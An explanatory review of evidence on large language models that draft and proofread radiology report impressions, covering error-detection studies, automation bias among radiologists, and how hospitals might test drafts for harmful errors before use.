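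CRIMSON did much worse in Bologna and colleagues' study than in its developers' own tests. The developers, Baharoon and colleagues, report correlations (tau) of 0.61–0.71 between its scores and significant errors, while the later study found 0.20–0.30 on its two datasets. Some decline was likely, because Bologna and colleagues ran CRIMSON with different language models and partly on scans for which it has no rules. Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 difficult cases with radiologists' help. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30, GREEN in 10 and ROUGE-L in 2. But the cases illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON, so its perfect result is weaker evidence that it outperforms the other metrics.

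More reasoning effort did not reliably help. With GREEN's instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.45 at low effort and 0.20 at high, while GPT-5.6 Sol changed little (0.43 and 0.40). Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-30B, raised its tau to 0.58 on reports like those it had trained on, but its tau was only 0.19 on the chest X-rays.

Bologna and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert one to three errors into correct reports. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one omission. The undercounting matters for impressions because omissions were among the most common differences clinicians found in drafts.

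### Proofreading tests with inserted errors

A proofreading model checks a single report for contradictions and omissions. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Gertz and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught 82.7% of 150 errors they had inserted, about as many as radiologists did.

Newer models did worse on a harder test. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four faulty copies of each of 256 reports, with one error per copy. GPT-4.1 recognised 66.5% of the copies as faulty, and Llama 3.3 recognised 54.0%. Combining GPT-4.1's results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports gives these rates:

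| Inserted error | Example | Found by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic inconsistency | The impression changes a stable cancer to a progressive one | 79% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | Urgent CT after a normal result | 78% |
| Wrong anatomical site | Left frontal lobe instead of right | 68% |
| Impossible or nonsensical finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% |

GPT-4.1 found two-thirds of the errors, so the paper's title and its statement that the models missed most of them understate that model's performance. Its score fell below half (48.2%) only when it also had to assign the error to the right category. The researchers used a basic prompt with no examples, and both models predate 2026. But every report in the test contained an error, so a model that answered "error" every time would have scored 100%. The test did not measure how often either model would have raised a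 false alarm.

Inserted errors are usually easier to find than real ones. When a researcher changes "right" to "left" in one sentence, the rest of the report often still says "right", so the text contradicts itself, whereas a radiologist who mistakes the side may repeat the mistake throughout. Researchers also choose errors that a reader can detect, and Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues had two radiologists verify theirs. At least one person has already missed a real error in a signed report. Real omissions can also be ambiguous, because some are deliberate.

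This argument rests mostly on how researchers build the tests. None of these studies tested one model on matched sets of inserted and real errors, which would measure the difference directly.

### Why rare errors produce many false alarms

Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 drafts, 2% of which contain an error. The proofreading model flags 90% of the faulty drafts (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the correct ones (its specificity).

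- Of the 200 faulty drafts, it flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 correct drafts, it flags 980.

The radiologists therefore receive 1,160 alarms, of which 180, or about 16%, are right. The model is right about 90% of drafts, but most of its alarms are wrong because there are 49 correct drafts for every faulty one. In general:

share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the proportion of drafts with an error, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the formula gives:

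| Drafts with an error | Alarms that are right, 90% specificity | Alarms that are right, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 31% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |

If 2% of drafts contain errors, raising the model's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of flagged drafts that contain an error only from 16% to 17%. To reduce unnecessary checks, a hospital needs a model that flags fewer correct drafts.

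### Proofreading real reports

In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, published in June 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms. They tested three systems on 1,000 real reports, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the main proofreader. In the simplest, o3 checked the whole report for errors using a single prompt. In the second, a cheaper model first extracted the findings and impression. The third added a step in which o3 re-examined each suspected error before flagging it.

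| System | Real errors found | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Extraction, detection, then a second look | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The second look halved the false alarms without discarding any real errors. In one false alarm it removed, the proofreader had flagged a contradiction between the chest section, which called the heart and great vessels normal, and the abdominal section, which described a compressed vein, although the two findings concerned different parts of the body.

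In most of a sample of 30 remaining false alarms, a system had flagged either two acceptable ways of describing the same thing or a discrepancy that the text did not support. Reviewers checked only the reports the systems flagged, so the study doesn't show how many errors all three systems missed.

Having radiologists check the alarms would cost far more than running the model. The third system cost $5.57 per 1,000 reports to run. The researchers estimated a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute, so spending one minute on each of the system's 88 alarms would cost about $417.

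Wang and colleagues in Kunming report much better results. They also ran Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on their 95,582 reports, 4.6% of which were faulty. The model flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. That works out to roughly 490 false alarms among 91,151 correct reports, or about 0.5%. The false alarm rate for Kim and colleagues' best system was about 7.5%.

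The higher proportion of faulty reports in Kunming explains only part of the difference. The definition of an error probably matters too, because the Kunming count included trivial slips, which are easier to settle than a disagreement about meaning. Qwen3 was right 75% of the time when it reported a contradiction between findings and impression, and 83% of the time when it reported an omission, a category that included diagnoses with no basis in the findings. For typing mistakes and other wrong words, its combined score for precision and recall was 0.98.

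In the paper's initial comparison, which included GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 came first with an accuracy of 0.96 on 10,000 of the reports, but its accuracy on the full set was 0.99. Random sampling cannot plausibly explain so large a difference, so the researchers may have changed the prompt or measured accuracy differently. Because only about 5% of the reports contained errors, a model that flagged none would also be right about 95% of the time.

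The model remained fairly accurate at a second hospital, with 44,839 reports. Its balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and correct reports equal weight, was 0.94 there and 0.98 at the first. However, the same two radiologists set the reference standard at both hospitals, and any error that they and the model all missed would not have lowered its score.

All these reports were written by humans. A drafting model may make more errors, in which case a larger share of a proofreader's alarms would be correct, or it may make different errors that a proofreader misses. The closest test on drafts is Zeng and colleagues' experiment, in which a second copy of Llama removed unsupported findings but left in every false use of "unchanged".

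### What a check against the findings can catch

A proofreading model works best when the draft directly contradicts the findings. Huang and colleagues gave Jev the original chest X-ray reports and 19,513 sentences from them, 8,723 with an inserted error. Jev caught 91.9% of the sentences in which the error reversed a finding. It was also very good at telling sentences with a changed location from correct ones. But the correct sentences in this test were already in the original report, while a good impression includes conclusions that the findings don't state.

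The invented patient shows where that difference matters:

| What happens | Can a check against the findings catch it? |
|---|---|
| The draft puts the growing nodule in the left lung | Usually, because the findings say "right" |
| The draft calls the nodule unchanged | Usually, because the findings say "previously 6 mm" |
| The draft omits the growing nodule | Often, if the model recognises its importance |
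| The draft says "adenocarcinoma" | Only if the model knows that a CT can't establish the cell type |
| The draft says "suspicious for primary lung cancer" | Nothing is wrong, but a strict check may flag it because the findings never mention cancer |
| The radiologist dictated "left" for a nodule on the right | No, if the rest of the report agrees |
| The radiologist overlooked the nodule | No |

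Instructing the model to flag only unreasonable inferences would stop it from flagging the line about suspected cancer. But the check would then depend on the model's medical judgment, which is what the hospital wanted to check.

Finding the errors in the last two rows requires the images. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) describes a test that could reveal such errors. Two radiologists judged generated reports for 97 studies against the X-rays and judged the original findings by the same rules instead of assuming those findings were correct. A proofreading model with access to the scan might also detect an overlooked nodule, but it could misread the image and raise false alarms.

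## What happens when a radiologist edits and signs a draft?

A mistake in a draft reaches the patient's record only if the radiologist misses it before signing. In most studies, radiologists finished reports faster when they edited a draft than when they had none. The evidence that they remove the errors is much weaker. The studies that checked final reports were too small or too loosely controlled to rule out an increase in errors, and in experiments with other kinds of AI, radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that draft whole reports from the images. No one appears to have published a prospective study (one planned in advance) of impressions drafted from text alone in live use.

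### A test with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked a board-certified radiologist and two residents to report on 20 chest CTs. Each reader edited a draft for half of the scans and a template describing a normal chest, the usual starting point for many radiologists, for the other half.

The drafts were simulations, because no model had looked at the scans. GPT-4 inserted the findings from the original reports into the template, then added one to three errors in half of the cases, such as a false finding or a missing one. An independent radiologist checked the 59 final reports for clinically significant errors. (A recording fault removed the sixtieth.)

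Reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft (P = 0.003), a saving of 24%. The abstract calls these figures averages, but they are medians, and the means are less impressive:

| | Mean, template | Mean, draft | Median, template | Median, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 717 s | 398 s | 678 s | 356 s |
| Reader 2 | 361 s | 322 s | 354 s | 312 s |
| Reader 3 | 947 s | 1,015 s | 904 s | 879 s |

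The mean time across the three readers fell by only about 14% with drafts. The first reader accounted for all of that drop, and the other two together were slightly slower.

The 30 final reports written with a draft contained 8 clinically significant errors, an average of 0.27 per report, and the 29 written with the template contained 11, an average of 0.38. The difference was not statistically significant, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can speed up reporting "while maintaining diagnostic accuracy".

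The counts are too small to support that conclusion. If the errors occurred independently, the true error rate with drafts could be anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with the template. Researchers would need roughly 800 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 25% increase, assuming the two methods were equally safe.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the planted errors remained after editing. About 15 of the 30 drafts should have contained at least one, so the readers must have removed some, unless many were too minor to count. The software helped by highlighting every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. This draws attention to an invented pleural effusion but not to a missed one, because a statement that there is no effusion isn't highlighted.

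The template has the same weakness, because "no pleural effusion" stays in the report until someone changes it. The study therefore compared two kinds of prewritten text. A radiologist who dictates an impression into an empty field has no prewritten text to overlook.

Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it. The team describes the study as a pilot and calls for a large trial with real drafts.

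### Whole reports in live use

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, June 2025) describes how radiologists at Northwestern, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago, used a model in daily practice between November 2023 and April 2024. The model drafted whole reports on plain X-rays, including the findings, using the images, one earlier study, basic clinical details and the radiologist's name.

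Radiologists spent a mean of 159.8 seconds on a report when they used a draft, 15.5% less than the 189.2 seconds they spent on matched X-rays before they had the model (P = 0.02). Reporting times did not change for colleagues who did not use the model, so a general speed-up across the hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

The time saved per report is uncertain. The two means differ by 29 seconds, and the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 55 seconds. The paper also reports a total saving of just over 63 hours across 11,980 X-rays, which is only 19 seconds each. The two figures may differ because the means come from a statistical model that adjusts for the radiologist and the type of X-ray.

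The radiologists edited the drafts before signing them, typically making 31 word changes per 100 words of draft in chest reports and 63 in reports on other parts of the body. Many of these edits may have been matters of taste, but the radiologists were evidently reading the text.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (P = 0.41) or writing quality (P = 0.06). The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately (0.37 out of 1 for chest X-rays and 0.41 for the rest), so they could have missed a real difference.

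The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports they have already signed. They found 16 among the 11,980 earlier reports and 17 among the 11,980 that used drafts. This is mildly reassuring, but the true rate with drafts could still be about half or double the earlier one. Neither count includes errors that both the radiologist and the referring doctor missed.

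The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open a template containing the draft, so they may have used the draft more on X-rays that suited it. Eight of the 14 authors report patents or patent applications.

Northwestern has since extended the approach to CT. In *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Carey previews a December 2025 conference talk on 52,230 CT studies, in which reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter.

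Editing a draft can also improve a report, at least for less experienced doctors. In the prospective study in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. Scores also varied less with drafts, possibly because the drafts mainly improved the weakest reports. A senior radiologist revised every report before it went out, which was safer than having one radiologist work alone.

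### How much time is there to save?

Changi General Hospital in Singapore achieved a much larger time saving without using an LLM to write the text. Image-reading software marked ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each finding. The accepted findings went into a structured template, which the radiologist could edit. According to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), the median time from opening an X-ray to finalising the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

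The eight radiologists read the same 1,054 X-rays twice, first without the software and then, after a four-week break, with it. Some of the time saved may be due to their having seen the images before. The two sessions also used different computer systems to record the times.

The time saving was 88% for X-rays with no findings and 43% for those with three or more. Drafts may also save less time on impressions that have to weigh several findings than on "no acute abnormality", although the study did not test impressions separately.

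The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one it had missed in only 3.1%. The software may have flagged too much and missed little, or radiologists may find it easier to delete a wrong finding than to notice a missing one. The researchers measured speed and did not assess accuracy, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations. The question is more pressing because the median time with the software's help was 12 seconds for X-rays it called normal.

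Two other studies show why speed alone is a poor measure. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers who could copy and edit a model's CT reports said their time per scan fell from about 26 to 13 minutes, but the researchers did not test whether the reports were accurate or safe. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes five radiologists who used drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Over the experiment, their average time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

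The article interprets the rise in approvals as growing trust. But if the drafts did not improve, the radiologists were approving text they would have changed at the start. That is harmless if they had only stopped making needless style changes, but dangerous if they had stopped checking the drafts.

### Impressions drafted from text

There is less evidence on impression drafts. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Only 11 concerned impressions or diagnostic conclusions written from findings or reports, and only five of the 101 were prospective or took place in real clinical work. The reviewers judged none to be at low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for safety and workload, and found no two studies with results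 similar enough to combine.

They describe the effects on workload as mixed, citing two studies that involved impressions. In the brain MRI study by Wang and colleagues, AI help cut radiologists' reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In the study by Serapio and colleagues, radiologists spent somewhat longer editing the model's impressions than editing those written by their colleagues.

The second comparison doesn't show that drafts slow radiologists down, because the colleagues' impressions were already finished and needed only minor edits. A radiologist without a draft has to compose the impression, which would usually take longer than editing a finished one. A fair test would time radiologists from the end of the findings to the signature, with and without a draft.

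The available figures from live use come mainly from companies that sell the drafts. Rad AI's *A Small Section on the Radiology Report With Outsized Impact* reports that early "power users" at one health system created MRI impressions 62% faster than non-users, but eager adopters may have been faster to begin with. The company also reports up to 47% fewer discrepancies in impressions at an academic centre, but that figure is the best result, and the study was still awaiting publication.

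Rad AI compared the work of 21 radiologists in Colorado before and after they began using its drafts. With the drafts, they dictated 80% fewer words per impression but spent only 30% less time on impressions. Reading and correcting the drafts probably took up much of the time they saved on dictation. That is a good sign for safety, because radiologists who spent 80% less time would have had little left for checking.

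Phadke and colleagues list prospective studies as future work. According to the systematic review, Li and colleagues' evaluation of MIRA covered efficiency, but the review doesn't give the result.

### Why radiologists accept wrong suggestions

People tend to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. Radiology researchers study it by deliberately showing image readers incorrect suggestions.

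The best-known experiment is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the procedure. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

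In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 90 chest X-rays. Radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT, first without AI and then in three sessions with sham AI results. The sham results labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

A third team, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, used a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

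| Experiment and readers | What the researchers measured | Without a wrong suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Correct ratings | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | Correct ratings | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Correct ratings | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancers missed | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
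| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy patients sent for CT | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |
| Chen's team | Cancers found | 71% | 39% |

(In the first three rows, the comparison is with mammograms for which the suggestion was right. In the others, it is with the same images read without AI.)

Experience helped in the first experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

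These percentages would not carry over to a hospital. The suggestions in the first experiment were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a product, although frequent errors might also have made readers more suspicious. In the second, the figures for missed cancers are very imprecise because they come from five radiologists reading four X-rays, or 20 readings per session. But all three experiments found large effects in the same direction.

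Chen's readers were much better at dismissing false alarms. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy breast, they cleared the patient more often than without AI (39% against 21%). Bernstein's radiologists, by contrast, also followed the false alarms. Eye-tracking showed that Chen's readers looked slightly less, and for slightly shorter periods, at cancers the AI had not marked. Nothing on the screen prompts a reader to check for a cancer the AI missed, whereas a false alarm gives them a mark to check.

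The way an AI result is presented also affects radiologists' decisions. When the sham AI drew a box around suspicious areas, Bernstein's radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that it had called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. They also sent slightly more healthy patients for CT when they believed the hospital would keep a record of the AI's result (86.0% against 80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI when its result is on record. Dratsch, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America, says that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Both could be right if accountability makes some doctors check more carefully and others choose the option that seems safer.

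Radiologists don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes second readers who reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

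### Does the same bias apply to impressions?

None of these experiments used drafted text. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident wording could worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of medical writing. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, with and without an LLM's drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors showed some automation bias when errors occurred. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

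Automation bias is probably weaker with impressions than with images, because the radiologist has already examined the scan and dictated the findings by the time the draft appears. A radiologist who has just said "previously 6 mm" about the invented patient's nodule is likely to object if the draft calls it unchanged. In the mammography experiments, by contrast, readers saw the suggestion while they were still deciding what the image showed.

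A radiologist who composes an impression has to go back over the findings and decide what they mean, and sometimes notices a mistake on the way. A radiologist reading a plausible draft may do this less thoroughly. Rad AI argues instead that reviewing a draft makes radiologists re-engage with the report. It says that in about 5% of reports they return to the findings and make a clinically meaningful change. That figure comes from the company's unpublished data, and it doesn't show an improvement without a count of how often radiologists made such changes before they had drafts.

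How good the checking has to be depends on how good the drafts are. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a serious error, *c* the share of those that the radiologist corrects, and *h* the share of impressions with a serious error when the radiologist writes them unaided. Ignoring any new errors introduced during editing, the drafts make signed impressions safer only if:

*d*(1 − *c*) < *h*

If 4% of drafts contain a serious error, compared with 1% of the impressions radiologists write unaided, the radiologist has to correct more than 75% of the faulty drafts for the signed impressions to have fewer serious errors than unaided ones. If 1.5% of drafts are faulty, correcting just over a third of those is enough. If the drafts are more accurate than the radiologist's own impressions, signing them unread would, on average, improve accuracy, though having the radiologist and the model check each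 other's work would still catch more errors.

No study described here measures *c* for impressions. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in drafts, asking radiologists to edit and sign them with the scan available, and counting the errors that remain. The planted errors would need to include omissions and false uses of "unchanged" as well as wrong sides, because a radiologist may catch one kind much more often than another.

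### When the software creates the mismatch

A correct draft can become wrong before the radiologist signs it. According to Microsoft's *Use Smart Impression*, Smart Impression runs in manual mode by default, but in automatic mode it creates the draft when the radiologist enters the impression section.

Microsoft warns in its instructions that if the radiologist changes the body of the report after generating the impression, the changes will not appear in the impression unless the radiologist generates it again. The new text then replaces everything in the impression field, including anything the radiologist has dictated there. The same applies to the separate recommendations field, if the report has one.

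Suppose the radiologist finishes the invented patient's findings, and the software correctly drafts the four items of the impression. The radiologist then looks at the scan again, notices a lump in the left adrenal gland, a common site for lung cancer to spread to, and adds it to the findings. The impression still doesn't mention it. If the radiologist signs now, an emergency doctor who reads only the impression won't learn about the lump.

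If a radiologist has a new finding to add after editing the draft, typing it into the existing impression by hand may be safer than generating the impression again. For example, the radiologist might have changed "probably benign" to "suspicious for primary lung cancer" and added that they had phoned the emergency doctor. A new draft would overwrite both edits and might bring back "probably benign".

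A similar problem occurs when a radiologist enters the impression section halfway through the findings to jot down a thought. This triggers the one automatic draft before the report is complete.

If radiologists using Smart Impression went back to change the findings as often as Rad AI says its own customers do, they would do so in about 500 of every 10,000 reports. Many of those changes would not require a different impression, and in many other cases radiologists would update it themselves. The impression can also be left out of date without AI, when someone writes it and then amends the findings, but radiologists who wrote the impression themselves are more likely to remember what it says.

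## What should a hospital check before using the drafts?

A hospital should test the drafts on its own reports and count the harmful errors, because the average rating can be high even when some drafts are dangerous. A test of 200 drafts will reveal common faults but can't show that harmful ones are rare. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error, reviewers would have to find no harmful errors in about 3,000 drafts. A regulator may not have done this work already. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, does not intend to enforce its medical device requirements for some software of this kind.

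### Choosing the reports

Results from another hospital are a weak guide, because the model, the prompt, the report template and the patients may all differ. In a systematic review, Huang and colleagues advise hospitals to test AI on the exact task they plan to use it for, under their own working conditions. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI tools in radiology, starts with an offline test on the hospital's own data, followed by a limited trial before full use.

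The offline test can use reports from the past few months, as long as the model did not train on them. If the dictation system keeps the findings as first dictated, the hospital should use that version, because archived reports contain the corrected text, which is cleaner than what the model will receive in daily use.

A random sample would be mostly routine scans, so the hospital should add extra reports of the kinds most likely to cause trouble. These include long reports and scans of several body regions, since the Peking University team's drafts scored worst on PET-CT. Follow-up scans also need extra attention, because both Zheng and colleagues and the brain MRI team excluded them. First scans are useful because there is no earlier scan to compare, so a draft that calls something "unchanged" has invented the comparison.

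The hospital then has to weight the results to match its real workload. Suppose 80% of its reports are routine and 20% are difficult, and it tests drafts for 500 of each. Reviewers find 1 harmful error in the routine group (0.2%) and 10 in the difficult group (2%). The raw error rate is 1.1%, but the rate in daily use would be 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%. At 100,000 reports a year, that is 560 harmful drafts, 400 of them for difficult reports. The hospital might reasonably use drafting for routine reports only.

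### Who judges the drafts, and against what

Two radiologists who did not write the report should judge each impression independently, and a third should settle disagreements. They need to see the scan as well as the text, because the text alone won't reveal what the original radiologist missed. A referring doctor should also read the impression alone and write down what they would do next. If the plan is wrong for the patient, the impression may have failed even though every statement in it is true.

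The hospital should not assume that the radiologists' original impressions are correct when it checks the drafts. It can mix them with the drafts, unlabelled, and have the reviewers judge both by the same rules. This also gives the radiologists' error rate for comparison.

The hospital should define a harmful error before the test begins, for example as one that would worsen the patient's care if the referring doctor believed it. In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved professional guidance on imaging AI, which it calls a practice parameter. In its announcement, the ACR (2026) advises practices to test AI tools locally before using them and to define "stop rules", the conditions for switching a tool off. In an earlier draft of the parameter, the ACR also asked practices to agree on acceptable performance before the evaluation.

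Reviewers should count each type of error separately, because the remedies differ and each type requires different evidence:

| What to count | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Omission of an important finding | The findings and the scan |
| Unsupported statement | The whole report and the patient's record |
| Wrong side, site or size | The findings and the scan |
| Wrong change over time | The earlier scans and reports |
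| Overcall or undercall | The scan and the patient's history |
| Missing or unsuitable advice | The patient's history and current guidelines |
| No usable draft | The software's log |

The last row, on failed or missing output, is easy to forget. Huang and colleagues assessed 68 technical validation studies and had high or serious concerns about how all of them handled such output. If testers discard blank or truncated drafts, the software looks more reliable than it is.

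### Why an average rating is a poor test of safety

Suppose reviewers score 1,000 drafts for correctness on a three-point scale. Ten drafts seriously misrepresent the patient and score 1, and the other 990 score 3. The average is 2.98, which looks nearly perfect, but at 100,000 reports a year the same rate would produce 1,000 dangerous drafts.

The ten dangerous drafts lower the average rating by only 0.02. In Phadke and colleagues' study, the original radiologists' average ratings of the three versions differed by up to 0.03, which could easily be chance. A hospital that compared two products by their average ratings could therefore miss that one produces a thousand dangerous drafts a year and the other produces none.

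Average ratings are still useful for style. If reviewers rate most drafts as too long, the hospital can change the prompt. To judge safety, it needs the number of harmful errors and the number of drafts checked.

### How many drafts to test

If a share *p* of all drafts contains a harmful error, the probability that *n* randomly chosen drafts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

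(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a hospital checks 200 drafts and finds no harmful error, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/200, or 1.5%. At 100,000 reports a year, up to 1,500 drafts could contain a harmful error. If radiologists corrected two-thirds of those, 500 would still reach patients' records. The true number could also be close to zero, but a test of 200 drafts is too small to establish that.

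To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 drafts without a harmful error. That would still allow up to 100 a year. If reviewers do find errors, the limit rises and the hospital needs a larger sample:

| Harmful errors found | Limit with 200 drafts | Limit with 3,000 drafts | Drafts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
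| 2 | 3.1% | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.26% | 7,800 |

A hospital that plans to check exactly 3,000 drafts will probably not get the error-free sample it needs, even from a fairly safe product. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors is only about 22%. A better plan is a larger sample, with the number of allowed errors decided in advance.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error. If a single reviewer catches 67% of harmful errors, which was the best radiologist's score in the Kunming test, the hospital needs about 4,500 drafts instead of 3,000. Two reviewers who miss errors independently would together catch about 89%, so the hospital would need about 3,400. In practice, they will tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the benefit is smaller. The hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting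 known errors in some of the drafts.

Few hospitals will do all this before they start. If two radiologists each spend five minutes per draft, checking 3,000 drafts takes 500 hours and costs about $142,000, at Kim and colleagues' estimate of $4.74 a minute for a radiologist's time. A cheaper plan is to test several hundred drafts offline, fix the common faults, and then run a limited trial in which radiologists check every draft closely. If reviewers then audit 60 original drafts a week, they will have checked more than 3,000 within a year. Until then, the hospital should not tell its radiologists that harmful errors are rare.

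A trial is also the only way to learn what happens after radiologists edit the drafts. Huang and colleagues recommend evaluating the final report as well as the draft. Reviewers should compare signed impressions that began as LLM drafts with ones that radiologists wrote unaided, using the same definition of harm for both.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The case for the following safeguards rests mainly on known failures and on experiments with other kinds of AI.

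Radiologists could state their own main conclusion before they see the draft. A radiologist who has already judged a nodule suspicious should find it easier to notice that the draft calls it benign. The evidence is indirect, because the automation bias experiments described above did not test whether committing to an answer first protects a radiologist editing text. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) warns that automation bias also causes omissions, when nothing prompts the user to act, and that it gets worse when there is little time.

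Writing a full impression before generating the draft would use up most of the time saved, but a note of a few words may be enough. With Smart Impression, the radiologist would have to write the note outside the impression field, because the draft replaces any text inside it. Microsoft says that dictation outside the field remains, so the radiologist would also have to delete the note before signing.

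The need to redraft after the findings change is better established, since Microsoft warns that an automatic draft won't reflect later changes. Software could check whether the findings changed after the draft was made and, if so, warn the radiologist before they sign. This check requires no medical judgment, so it should be reliable. The warning should show the old and new drafts side by side so that the radiologist can keep any corrections they made to the old one.

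A drafting program could also link each statement in the impression to the sentence in the findings that supports it. If the draft calls a nodule "unchanged" and the link leads to "previously 6 mm", the radiologist can easily see the contradiction. If a statement has no link, the radiologist knows to check why. FDA similarly advises developers to show the patient-specific information behind a recommendation, though this advice is based on regulatory reasoning, not evidence from a trial.

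Links have two weaknesses. A model that writes a false statement may also link it to an irrelevant sentence, and the link may make the statement look more trustworthy. Links from the impression also can't reveal omissions, because an omitted finding has no statement to link from. To reveal omissions, the software would have to highlight every abnormal finding that the impression doesn't mention.

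Audits of signed reports can catch what these measures miss, if the auditors see the scan. In its earlier draft, the ACR suggested tracking how often users override or modify an AI tool's output. Fewer edits could mean better drafts or less checking, so hospitals should also audit reports that radiologists signed without edits.

The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets practices compare their AI tools' performance with national results. It lists image-reading uses, such as detecting a pulmonary embolism, but not impression drafting, so hospitals will have to audit the drafts themselves for now.

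Earlier test results may not hold after a model update, because a newer model can be worse at a particular task, as the Peking University tests showed. The hospital should keep a fixed set of test reports, including every report that has produced a harmful draft, and rerun it after any change to the model, prompt or report template. Reviewers can concentrate on the drafts whose meaning has changed. Even if 300 drafts from the new version contain no errors, that only shows that its error rate is probably below 1%, so the weekly audits have to continue.

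The hospital can retest only if it knows about the update. The ACR's earlier draft asked manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version, and a hospital can require this in its contract. Its control over updates also depends on how it obtains the software. In her editorial on LLM-RadSum, which AuntMinnie quotes, Merel Huisman lists several options for hospitals, including adapting a model locally, using a proprietary one, or waiting for established vendors. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can keep the same version for as long as it likes, while a vendor may update a hosted model on its own schedule.

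### Who answers for a signed report

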